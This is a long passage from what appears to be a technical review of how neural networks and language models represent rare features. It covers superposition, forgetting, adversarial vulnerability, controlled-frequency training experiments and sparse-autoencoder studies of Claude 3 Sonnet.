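A wider layer lowers the loss in both regimes, but for different reasons. Under weak superposition, the loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the ignored features, and a wider layer represents more features. How fast the loss falls therefore depends on how many rare features there are and how rare they are. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between two typical directions is about 1/m in a layer of width m, so doubling the width halves the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions.

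Even in strong superposition, rarer features overlap more than frequent ones. Only about m²/2 directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another in the required way, and these directions represent the frequent features.

The length of a feature's direction is a less reliable sign of how well the feature is represented. Liu and colleagues found that frequent features tended to have longer directions, whereas Guo and colleagues found that, among represented features, the frequent ones had slightly shorter directions because they needed less filtering. The two groups trained their networks differently, which may explain the disagreement. Both found that frequent features overlap less with others.

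Liu and colleagues then looked for strong superposition in four families of open language models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used its row in the model's final matrix as its direction. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as the width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. Both results fit strong superposition, at least for tokens. But by the m²/2 rule, a layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for about 8.4 million nearly perpendicular directions, far more than the 128,000 tokens such a model might have. Its middle layers could represent far more concepts than there are tokens, and the token result doesn't show how crowded those concepts are.

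Narrow language models may also drop features. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow models to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width, the narrow models' loss levelled off at a floor, which Guo and colleagues attribute to discarded features.

### Features that matter only in some contexts

A misspelt name matters much more in a program than in a chat. A network might pair up features that matter at different times, since it would need an accurate reading of at most one of them at any moment. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* describes a test of this idea with 20 features and 10 dimensions. Half the features counted towards the loss only when the input was labelled a comedy, and the other half only when it was labelled a tragedy. The label did not affect the feature values, and the network did not receive it.

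The networks represented about 16 to 18 features, the same as networks trained with fixed importance, and they paired features within the comedy group as readily as across the two groups. If repetition matters only in comedies and exclamation marks only in tragedies, but the two share a direction, exclamation marks that occur in comedies still disturb the reading of repetition. Because the label was independent of the values, counting a feature fully in half the inputs also gave exactly the same average loss as counting it at half importance in all of them.

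When the features themselves, and not only their importance, were zero in the wrong context, the networks instead represented all 20 features, with no interference within either group. This suggests that a network able to recognise the context would do better to represent "repetition in a comedy" than repetition in general. The component in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to a misspelling in a program but not in a chat message looks like such a feature. A strict domain might therefore lead to separate features for its own errors, even without any extra penalty on them. The experimenter constructed the features in this experiment, so it doesn't establish that a network would build such features by itself.

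### Overlap and forgetting

If two features share a direction, further training on one might damage the other. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, tracked this for each feature. They generated artificial signals from known features and trained a classifier on a sequence of tasks, each using its own set of features. During later tasks they also trained it on a small store of old examples. At regular intervals they fed it a signal containing a single feature and recorded the feature's strength, which is the length of the resulting activation vector, and its overlap, which is the total squared projection of the other features onto its direction. They then fitted an equation for how strength changed over time.

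Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost strength fastest. Strong features persisted even when their overlap was high, and according to the fitted equation, overlap sometimes helped them slightly. Overlap alone therefore did not cause forgetting. Recently learned features were more fragile than older ones. Sparser inputs produced more overlap, but they also tended to produce stronger features, which offset some of the risk of forgetting.

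These results suggest that rare concepts are especially prone to being forgotten. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, rare features had shorter directions and larger overlaps, the same combination that Wasilewski and colleagues found most fragile. But no one has tested this connection in a single experiment. Wasilewski and colleagues made all features equally sparse, so they did not compare rare features with common ones, and they measured forgetting by the length of a feature's activation vector rather than by the classifier's mistakes. The terms in their fitted equation also varied between runs, although the main pattern was stable.

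### Overlap and deliberate attacks

Attackers can exploit overlap between features by making many small interferences add up. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions at 30 levels of sparsity. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped markedly where the features formed opposed pairs. Vulnerability evidently depends on how the feature directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

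Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in the other direction. They trained networks partly on attacked inputs (adversarial training), and the networks ended up with less superposition. Average interference in the ordinary networks they compared was about twice that in the robust ones. Adversarial training increases the penalty for certain errors by adding the errors on attacked inputs to the loss. In these networks, the added penalty led to fewer features with less interference between them.

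In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that a dedicated dimension protects a feature. They forced the direction of one class to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks that turned one of the remaining classes into another then left the inputs of the protected class unchanged. As the researchers added classes without adding dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steadily.

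The same pattern appeared in image classifiers. With ten classes and a two-dimensional layer before the output, the interference between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 when that layer had ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons.

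Liu and colleagues found that more weight decay meant fewer features and less superposition. But a classifier has to keep all its classes. When Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay in a classifier without a narrow layer, its activations shrank from about 29 effective dimensions to 6, and attacks followed the interference pattern more closely. A setting that shrinks the available space reduces overlap if the network can drop features, but increases it if the network has to keep them all.

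### Which features adversarial training removes

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features disappear during adversarial training. Elimadi made 30 of 100 features large (values up to 6) and the other 70 small (values up to 0.2). Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary networks kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

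The set-up accounts for much of this result. The attacks could change the input by a tenth of its average size, which at the highest sparsity is roughly 1, or about five times the largest value of a small feature. An attacker could therefore overwrite a small feature completely, so representing it was of little use. Dropping it also added little to the total error, because squared errors on a large feature can be 900 times as big. Elimadi varied the size of the features and not their frequency, so the experiment does not show that adversarial training removes features because they are rare.

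Evidence from larger networks is less consistent. Gorton and Lewis could not directly count the features in ResNet-18, an image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for robust versions of the classifier, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, though a weaker one raised it only to 128.

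Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can either increase or reduce the number of features a network uses. They estimated this number from each latent's share of the total activation. Four latents with equal shares count as four features, while shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 count as about 3.4. Adversarial training increased the number and made the network more robust when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. It reduced the number when the task was harder or the network was smaller.

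The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis and of Elimadi had five times as many features as dimensions, so space was scarce from the start. The results are compatible if a higher penalty for errors forces a network to drop features when space is scarce but can lead it to add features when there is room.

### What the experimenter supplies

In all the toy networks, the features are defined before training begins, and each is supplied as a separate number or at least as a known component of the signal. A language model has to construct its own features from tokens, and it may divide harm into many features or merge it with something else. In a simple case of merging produced by Elhage and colleagues, two features always occurred together and the network had room for only one, so it represented their sum and ignored the difference between them. Whether a network treats two features as one concept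 can therefore depend on how much room it has.

Most of the experiments also make the features independent. Elhage and colleagues tried some correlated groups and found that networks tend to represent features that occur together in perpendicular directions. But they chose those correlations themselves, and the correlations among concepts in a large body of text are unknown.

Importance is the most artificial part of these networks, because the experimenter picks its value. In a language model, a feature's importance depends on how much it improves predictions given everything else the model represents, so it can change during training. These networks also have no counterpart to strict rules. They copy their input, so an output of 0.8 instead of 0.9 is nearly right, whereas a round bracket in place of a square one breaks a program.

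Finally, rare features in these experiments appear in a small share of the examples, but they still appear many times. Liu and colleagues generated new data at every step, for a total of at least 40 million examples per run. With 1,000 features and frequencies inversely proportional to rank, even the rarest feature appears in more than 5,000 examples. An obscure fact may appear only a handful of times in a language model's training data.

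## Language models trained with rare material at controlled frequencies

The rarity of a concept in real text is hard to measure because the same fact or skill appears in many wordings. To control rarity, researchers invent material that ordinary text doesn't contain and mix it into a language model's training data at a rate they choose. Huang and colleagues inserted small puzzles into ordinary text, and Gu and colleagues added biographies of invented people. In both studies, small models failed to learn rare material that they could often learn when it was more common.

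### Thirty-two tasks in one layer

Before training language models, Huang and colleagues used a simulation to test their utility theorem, which ranks directions by frequency times variance. Each input was a list of 1,024 random numbers. Each of 32 tasks required the network to reproduce a separate block of those numbers at different strengths. All the tasks shared one layer. Their frequencies fell as a power of rank, and in one setting the rarest task supplied 0.25 per cent of the examples.

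The losses of the trained networks matched the theorem's predictions. In the simplest version, where each task needed only one direction, a network of width N learned almost exactly the N most common tasks. Even after a million training steps, ten times the usual number, the network did no better than guessing the average on the tasks that didn't fit.

A further experiment kept the rare task's overall frequency fixed and changed only the gaps between its appearances. The researchers withheld the task for a set number of updates, then compensated with a single batch containing many rare examples, about 390 out of 512 after a gap of 1,280 updates. Narrow networks learned a little of the task from each such batch and forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained more and built on it. Longer gaps impaired learning at every width, but far more in narrow networks, as you would expect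 if updates from common tasks overwrite what a network has just learned.

### Puzzles hidden in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues used the training pipeline of OLMo, an open family of language models, to train models with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The puzzles used 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a secret number from 0 to 99. In the comparison puzzle, two of these tokens appear in a row, followed by one label word if the first number is smaller and another if it isn't. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that the secret number of "address" is smaller than that of "analyze". In the modular-addition puzzle, the third token's number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

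Each puzzle has 10,000 possible pairs. The models trained on half of them and were tested on the other half to see whether they had learned the rule or only the examples. Puzzle frequency ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, the comparison puzzle appeared once in every ten batches of about 4 million tokens each. Even then, a full run contained about 5,000 examples, enough to show each training pair once.

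Larger models learned the puzzles at lower frequencies and did better on pairs they had never seen. When the comparison puzzle appeared about 10 to 100 times per batch, size mainly affected how fast models learned. Models that were equally good at ordinary text were about equally good at the puzzle, whatever their size. At one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their losses on the puzzle levelled off at different values. In modular addition, only larger models that saw the puzzle relatively often moved from memorising pairs to solving new ones.

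The gap experiment gave a similar result here. When the researchers replaced one example per batch with 100 examples every 100 batches, the loss on the puzzle rose, although the total number of examples was the same. Shorter gaps made almost no difference.

### What the models represented

For the comparison puzzle, Huang and colleagues then searched for a direction in the activations that held a token's secret number. They tested a direction by copying the value along it from one input to another and checking whether the model answered as though the number itself had changed. In a model that had learned the puzzle, one direction in the first layer passed this test 96 per cent of the time.

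Modular addition takes more directions. Networks that solve it typically represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so the researchers counted the waves at each layer that accounted for more than twice an even share of the variance. The count was higher in models that saw the addition puzzle more often and in larger models.

This is direct evidence that frequency changes how much machinery a language model has for a task, because the researchers set the frequency themselves. The comparison across model sizes is harder to interpret because the wave count is a total over all layers, and the smallest model has 8 layers while the others have 16. The wave count also rises with accuracy on unseen pairs, so it may mostly distinguish models that learned the rule from models that didn't. This evidence doesn't show that a model that has already learned a rule keeps adding machinery as the rule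 becomes more common.

Huang and colleagues tested whether training on ordinary text overwrites what a model has learned about the comparison puzzle. They did this by comparing gradients, which are the changes to the weights that training on a batch of text would make. They picked the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients for the puzzle and worked out the direction of change that would most improve performance on it. They then measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text lined up with that direction, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The similarity averaged less than 0.0001 (with a spread of 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.10 (with a spread of 0.09) in the 20-million-parameter model.

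Ordinary text therefore kept moving the small model's puzzle neurons along the line that the puzzle needed. The average movement was positive, which could even help, but the swings are more worrying because they are about as large as the useful signal that the 1-billion-parameter model received when the puzzle appeared (0.08). The gradients show that the two kinds of text interfere, though they were measured for only one puzzle and one layer. The evidence of forgetting comes from the puzzle loss, which showed that larger models forgot less between appearances of the puzzle.

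### How many bits a parameter holds

A model might also fail to learn rare facts because it lacks the capacity to store them. To measure that capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models only on biographies of invented people. They had drawn every detail at random from a known list, so they could calculate that each biography contained about 47 bits of information, not counting the name.

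Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Some architectures did worse than others at 100 appearances but not at 1,000, so architecture can matter for rare facts even when it makes no difference for common ones. Allen-Zhu and Li also report a preliminary observation that removing the last layer of a model near its storage limit could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, which suggests that such models have few spare copies.

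Later estimates of storage capacity vary with what the model has to store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much better a trained model could compress strings of random tokens. They found about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. *Linger and Lose* (2026) uses a similar method and gives 3.0 to 3.3 bits for models with 10 and 25 million parameters, and 2.5 to 2.7 for one with 50 million. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of about 2 bits for adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the earlier work as a range of 2 to 4 bits.

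The low end of that range is enough to judge the experiments of Gu and colleagues. Their smallest collection for the main experiments had 320,000 biographies, or about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters can hold 140 million bits, about nine times what the collection contains.

### Biographies mixed with web text

Gu and colleagues trained models with the Pythia architecture, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a mixture of biographies and educational web pages. They then prompted each model with the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact exactly.

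The 70-million-parameter models were trained on 32 billion tokens. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the tokens or less, the models recalled 0.4 per cent of the facts, which is what guessing would achieve. As the share rose from 25 to 45 per cent in steps of five percentage points, recall rose from 0.8 per cent to 7, 28, 40 and then 58 per cent. Model size had a similar threshold. With the share fixed, recall stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose quickly to more than 60 per cent.

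To test whether more exposure to the biographies would help the low-share models, Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model with a 20 per cent share for 16 times as long. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, compared with about 400 times at a 40 per cent share, but the model still recalled almost nothing.

### Why repetition is not enough

More training increases the number of times a model sees a biography, but it increases the amount of web text in proportion. With a 20 per cent share, each of the 320,000 biographies appears once every 160 million tokens, however long the run lasts, and with a 40 per cent share, once every 80 million. The knapsack argument explains why this frequency matters at the optimum. If a bit of capacity reduces the loss more when the model uses it for web text, that remains true however many times the biographies have appeared. During training,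 a longer run adds rounds of learning and forgetting without shortening the interval in which the model forgets.

The runs with 410-million-parameter models separate the interval between appearances from the number of appearances even more clearly. Gu and colleagues trained some of these models on all 1.28 million biographies in a larger collection and others on random subsets. They measured recall over the whole collection, so the table rescales it to the people each model had seen. The table's appearance counts and intervals are based on a length of about 100 tokens per biography.

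| People in the training data | Biographies' share of tokens | Appearances of each biography | One appearance per | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million (longer run) | 20% | 200 | 640 million tokens | near 0% |
| 1.28 million | 30% | 75 | 430 million | near 0% |
| 800,000 | 20% | 80 | 400 million | 2% |
| 720,000 | 20% | 90 | 360 million | 70% |
| 640,000 | 20% | 100 | 320 million | 75% |
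| 1.28 million | 40% | 100 | 320 million | 80% |
| 320,000 | 20% | 200 | 160 million | 93% |

Recall rises steadily as the interval shortens, but it doesn't follow the number of appearances. Biographies that appeared 200 times had the best recall in one run and nearly the worst in another. Limited capacity can't explain the failures, since a model of the same size recalled 80 per cent of the full collection when the share was 40 per cent. Recall depends on each individual fact's share, so a combined share of 30 per cent has no special significance. The biographies needed a large combined share only because there were so many of them.

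The threshold may not be absolute. As the share fell below 40 per cent, the training needed to reach a given recall grew faster and faster. At a share of 25 per cent, it was more than twice the amount predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares. An even longer run might eventually succeed, but the training required soon becomes impractical.

Gu and colleagues also tested how the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact depends on the model's size. Their theory and web data implied that this threshold should fall as models grow, in proportion to model size to the power −1.28. In their experiment, the exponent was −1.15. Among published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger ones also answered questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects. That evidence is weaker because it uses page views to estimate frequency in the training data.

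### Two ways to raise a fact's share

One remedy, already shown in the table, is to remove some of the facts. With biographies at 20 per cent of the tokens, a model trained on the full collection learned almost none of it, while a model trained on only 720,000 of the people learned about 500,000 of them. When 800,000 were kept, recall collapsed again.

The other remedy is to state the facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues tested this by continuing to train an existing 410-million-parameter model on data that included Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people. They added short entries giving only a name, a birth date and an occupation, while keeping biographical text at 10 per cent of the training data. Adding short entries equal to a tenth of the original biographical text made each fact about twice as frequent, and the model learned four times as many facts. At three tenths, each fact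 was about three times as frequent and the model learned 20 times as many. On the same data, dropping half of the people quadrupled the number of facts learned.

Both remedies help the model learn the facts that remain, but subsampling leaves out some people and the short entries leave out whatever doesn't fit the format. A developer who wants a small model to recall particular facts about a rare danger may do better with a few short statements, repeated often, than with a large, varied collection of texts.

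### What the rest of the data contains

Whether a model learns a fact depends on the rest of its training data, even when the fact's share of the data and number of appearances are fixed. In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, useful biographies always made up an eighth of the tokens, and each appeared 100 times. When the remaining tokens came from biographies of a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom the model never saw, it stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than when it trained on the useful biographies alone. When the remaining tokens repeatedly described only 1,000 people, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without them.

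Huang and colleagues' account of training may explain this. A model soon learns everything in the biographies of 1,000 people, after which those biographies hardly change its weights. An endless supply of new people keeps producing large updates. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a special token at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss of storage from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token presumably lets the model treat the two kinds of text differently, so they interfere less.

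Repetition eventually worked in these experiments, unlike in those of Gu and colleagues. After seeing each useful biography 1,000 times, the model stored only 1.3 times less than a model trained on the useful biographies alone, 100 times each. The results probably differ because of the competing text. The biographies of 100 million other people contained almost nothing the model could learn, so they slowed it down without taking up much capacity. Web text has patterns that remain worth learning, so it competes for capacity throughout training.

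### Noise and the order of training

Two studies from late 2026 found that models can learn rare or late material less well because of training choices unrelated to its frequency. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) examined 4-bit training, which saves computation by rounding the numbers in most of a model's calculations to very low precision. They mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. A 4-bit model needed about 1.5 times as many appearances as a 16-bit model to reach the same recall, although its loss on web text was only 2 per cent higher. When the two were compared at equal loss, the 4-bit model still needed about 1.2 times as many.

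The average loss barely reflects such a deficit because rare facts contribute so little to it. In Lu and Zhang's data, four ninths of the people appeared eight times or fewer, and they accounted for only 3 per cent of the biographical text. The researchers traced part of the problem to random errors in the gradients. Errors of the size that rounding produces slowed the learning of facts while barely changing the loss. A developer who judges a training method by its average loss could therefore reduce a model's knowledge of rare facts without noticing.

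Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the effect of training order. They trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish and then mostly on English. These models ended up worse at English than models that had started with English. In simpler image networks, small networks reused many of the early data's units for the later data, while larger ones tended to use different units. Replacing some of the language models' early updates with English made their English less impaired. But the models that started with English were also trained on far more of it in total, and the replacement added English too, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of order.

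*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) suggests that small models need to see rare material more often than larger ones. The best number of repetitions of a high-quality source was about 5 for models with 757 million and 1.17 billion parameters, but about 24 for a model with 30 million.

### Complexity and the cost of an error

There is less evidence on complexity than on frequency. Huang and colleagues varied complexity only in the 32-task simulation, where they made the rarest task the most complex and the most common task the simplest. Utility still predicted the losses, but frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. For example, the network learned the third direction of the rarest and most complex task before some later directions of more common tasks.

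Under the utility rule, a complex task can get more machinery than a simple one and still have a smaller share of its variance explained. Suppose two equally common tasks have eight directions each, with variances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on for the simple task and 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for the complex one. A network of width 6 represents two of the simple task's directions and four of the complex task's, yet it leaves 23 per cent of the complex task's variance unexplained, compared with 18 per cent for the simple task. Having many features for a domain therefore does not guarantee that a model handles it well.

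The OLMo experiments varied only frequency, because Huang and colleagues considered the complexity of a natural task too hard to define. The biographies that Gu and colleagues used allow one comparison of complexity at equal frequency, since each contains a birth date as well as simpler facts. When biographies made up 40 per cent of the training data, one set of 70-million-parameter models recalled 17 per cent of birth dates but 41 to 51 per cent of birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. The low score for birth dates may reflect the strictness of the test more than any lack of machinery for dates, because an answer counts as correct only if the day, month and year are all right. If errors in the three parts were independent, a model that got each part right 55 per cent of the time would also score 17 per cent.

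General rules can have thresholds too. Gu and colleagues added exercises in finding the largest of 30 numbers, which made up less than 0.01 per cent of the training tokens in one mixture. A 70-million-parameter model solved 60 per cent of new exercises after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, although there are 10⁶⁰ possible lists. Recall or accuracy again stayed low until the share of training data or the model size reached some threshold, then rose sharply. One rule that covers every case needed a far smaller share of the training data than hundreds of thousands of separate facts, which needed around a third.

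None of these experiments varied the penalty for errors; every token had the same weight in the loss. Training on Gu and colleagues' mixture with more weight on biography errors would test whether a higher penalty can make up for rarity. By their formula, giving those errors about 2.7 times the weight at a 20 per cent share creates the same trade-off as a 40 per cent share with normal weights, but each biography would still appear only once every 160 million tokens. If a 70-million-parameter model then recalled 40 per cent of the facts, the higher penalty would have made up for the rarity. If it still recalled almost none, the long interval between appearances would be the more likely obstacle.

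## Which rare concepts have their own features and neurons in trained models

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues found dedicated latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, even in their largest sparse autoencoder. Either the model represents the others without giving each one its own feature, or the features exist and the search missed them.

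Gu and colleagues controlled how often each fact appeared in their experiments with invented people. Researchers don't have that control when they study a model trained on ordinary text, such as Claude. They have to count how often a concept like the London borough of Havering or Bexley appears, then look for the features and neurons that represent it, and they can make mistakes at both steps.

### Elements, cities, animals and foods in Claude 3 Sonnet

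To find the latents for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a human rater decided whether the description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, barely qualified, but one of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman didn't. Because they checked only the five most active latents, they could miss others for the same concept.

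They then tested how having a latent related to a concept's frequency, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that had few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. The count is too high for a few names, such as the element lead. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while those with few or no mentions did not. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar in all four categories.

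This threshold frequency was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the SAE | Share dead | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at roughly one mention per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
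| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain the pattern. Under this law, the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n. If an SAE has N live latents, one for each of the N most common concepts, the rarest of these concepts has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

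Some of the latents counted as dead in the largest SAE may respond to rare concepts, because the definition of "dead" relies on a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that responded only to a concept mentioned once every 12 million tokens would have a 43 per cent chance of not activating in that sample.

### A threshold that moves with the tool

All three SAEs describe the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so whatever the model has for cadmium was the same each time. The threshold still fell more than elevenfold from the smallest SAE to the largest, so it is a threshold for the SAE. If the model has its own threshold, it is probably lower than all three.

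Templeton and colleagues also note that they trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare in the model's training was also rare in the SAE's. A missing latent could mean that the model never formed the feature, or that the SAE was trained on too few examples to learn it.

The second explanation is plausible because an SAE is also a network with limited capacity. A latent for cadmium reduces the SAE's reconstruction error only when cadmium comes up, so the rarer cadmium is, the less useful the latent is, as in the model of Huang and colleagues. An SAE would therefore favour common elements even if the language model gave the same capacity to all of them.

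In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this effect with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same number of latents as directions. Every direction had the same length, so no feature was better represented than another. They tested one version where all the features were equally frequent and another where frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000.

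The clearest comparison comes from TopK, a design that allows only a fixed number of latents to be active at once. It recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common, but only 43 per cent when their frequencies differed, missing the rare ones. Three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent when frequencies differed, almost all of them the most frequent features, but they had also failed when frequencies were equal, so rarity doesn't fully explain their poor results.

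All four designs still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the unequal version. At these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features supply more than half of all the activity, and the most common 43 per cent supply almost 99 per cent, so an SAE can miss most of the features without lowering its reconstruction score much.

We would therefore expect the frequency curve for Claude 3 Sonnet whether or not the model itself devotes less machinery to rare concepts. To find out which is true, one could keep the model fixed and train a new SAE on text with many extra passages about the missing boroughs. If latents for those boroughs then appeared, the information was already in the activations, and the original SAE had been trained on too few examples of it.

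### Splitting, absorption and near-random directions

An SAE may have too few latents for rare concepts and too many for common ones. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven more specific ones in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. The larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes, while the smallest had none near its San Francisco latent, so not all the extra latents come from splitting.

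The model does not necessarily have eleven features for San Francisco, because training can favor a dictionary with more latents than there are real distinctions in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data came from two clouds of random points in 100 dimensions, so the only real distinction was which cloud a point belonged to. A dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. With many latents available, one is likely to lie close to any given point, so describing that point adds little to the loss. The same researchers found a simple two-way distinction in GPT-2 Small spread over at least ten latents, most of which responded to separate and seemingly arbitrary sets of prompts.

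An SAE latent for a general concept can also fail to activate on some examples of that concept. Suppose that one latent stands for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". If both activate on "short", the SAE incurs its sparsity penalty twice. If the "short" latent's direction also includes the S component, the first latent can stay inactive, which halves the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this in Gemma 2 2B and called it absorption. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and zeroing the latent for "short" sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. A latent for a specific concept may therefore include much of a general one, and the general concept's latent can look unreliable even when the model's own feature is reliable.

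Latents for rare things are also the least likely to reappear when an SAE is retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), also covered in the survey, found that the latents missing from a second SAE responded mostly to infrequent surface details of the text. Together, though, these latents occupied much the same subspace in each run, so the information was evidently stable and the SAEs divided it into latents differently each time.

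Even the latents that researchers do find pose a difficulty, because SAEs with near-random latents can score about as well as ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each latent's direction close to a random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe a latent from the texts that activated it most, and another use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The near-random SAEs scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. On a test of whether single latents could identify properties such as sentiment or language, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, the near-random SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

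"Near-random" slightly overstates the constraint, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn about 37 degrees towards it and reach a cosine of 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6 and the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, but the score for identifying properties hardly changed. Shi and colleagues add that the rest of each SAE still learned normally, and that another test, based on how GPT-2 works out who received something in a sentence, clearly separates trained directions from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

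The result limits what we can conclude from finding a latent for a rare concept. If a latent responds only to cadmium, the model's activations for cadmium must differ from those for other elements. But the model may still have no direction reserved for cadmium, because an SAE can learn when to activate a latent without learning a meaningful direction for it.

### A detector of its own or a combination

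Templeton and colleagues note that a model doesn't need a feature for New York City if it has one for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state". Together these identify the city, provided "large" excludes Buffalo. Such combinations are the most natural explanation for the boroughs that lack their own features. A model with features for London local government, points of the compass and a few landmarks could tell the boroughs apart and answer questions about them without a separate feature for any of them.

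A model can represent many rare concepts with relatively few features by combining them. With 100 features for kinds of place and 100 for regions, it can represent 10,000 pairings of place and region, and each of the 200 features is useful far more often than any one pairing. Rare concepts made from common parts may also be less likely to be forgotten, because ordinary text keeps activating the features for those parts.

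The disadvantage is that the model can mix up combinations. If a passage mentions a big city in Texas and a village in New York state, both of the features that together represent New York City are active, even though the passage doesn't mention it. A dedicated feature avoids this, as does any mechanism that tracks which property belongs to which place. Transformers can do some of this tracking by holding information about different words at different positions.

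The frequency curve therefore describes how many concepts have a detector that an SAE of a given size can isolate, and the model may be able to represent others. Showing that a concept has its own detector would require removing that detector and finding that the model loses the concept but keeps closely related ones. If removing a detector for Havering also made the model lose half of east London, that would suggest the model represents Havering through a combination of detectors.

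### Neurons that serve rare tokens as a group

Neurons exist whether or not anyone trains an SAE, so evidence from them avoids the confound. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) examined the last layer of neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which acts almost directly on next-token probabilities. They replaced each neuron's activation in turn with its average value and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed, in either direction.

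When the neurons were ranked by influence, most of the influential ones followed a power law, in which influence falls by a constant factor each time the rank doubles. A small group at the top had more influence than the power law predicted. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, this group made up 1.7 per cent of the layer, or about 70 neurons. It was absent early in training and emerged gradually. At the bottom of the ranking, 87 per cent of the neurons had almost no influence.

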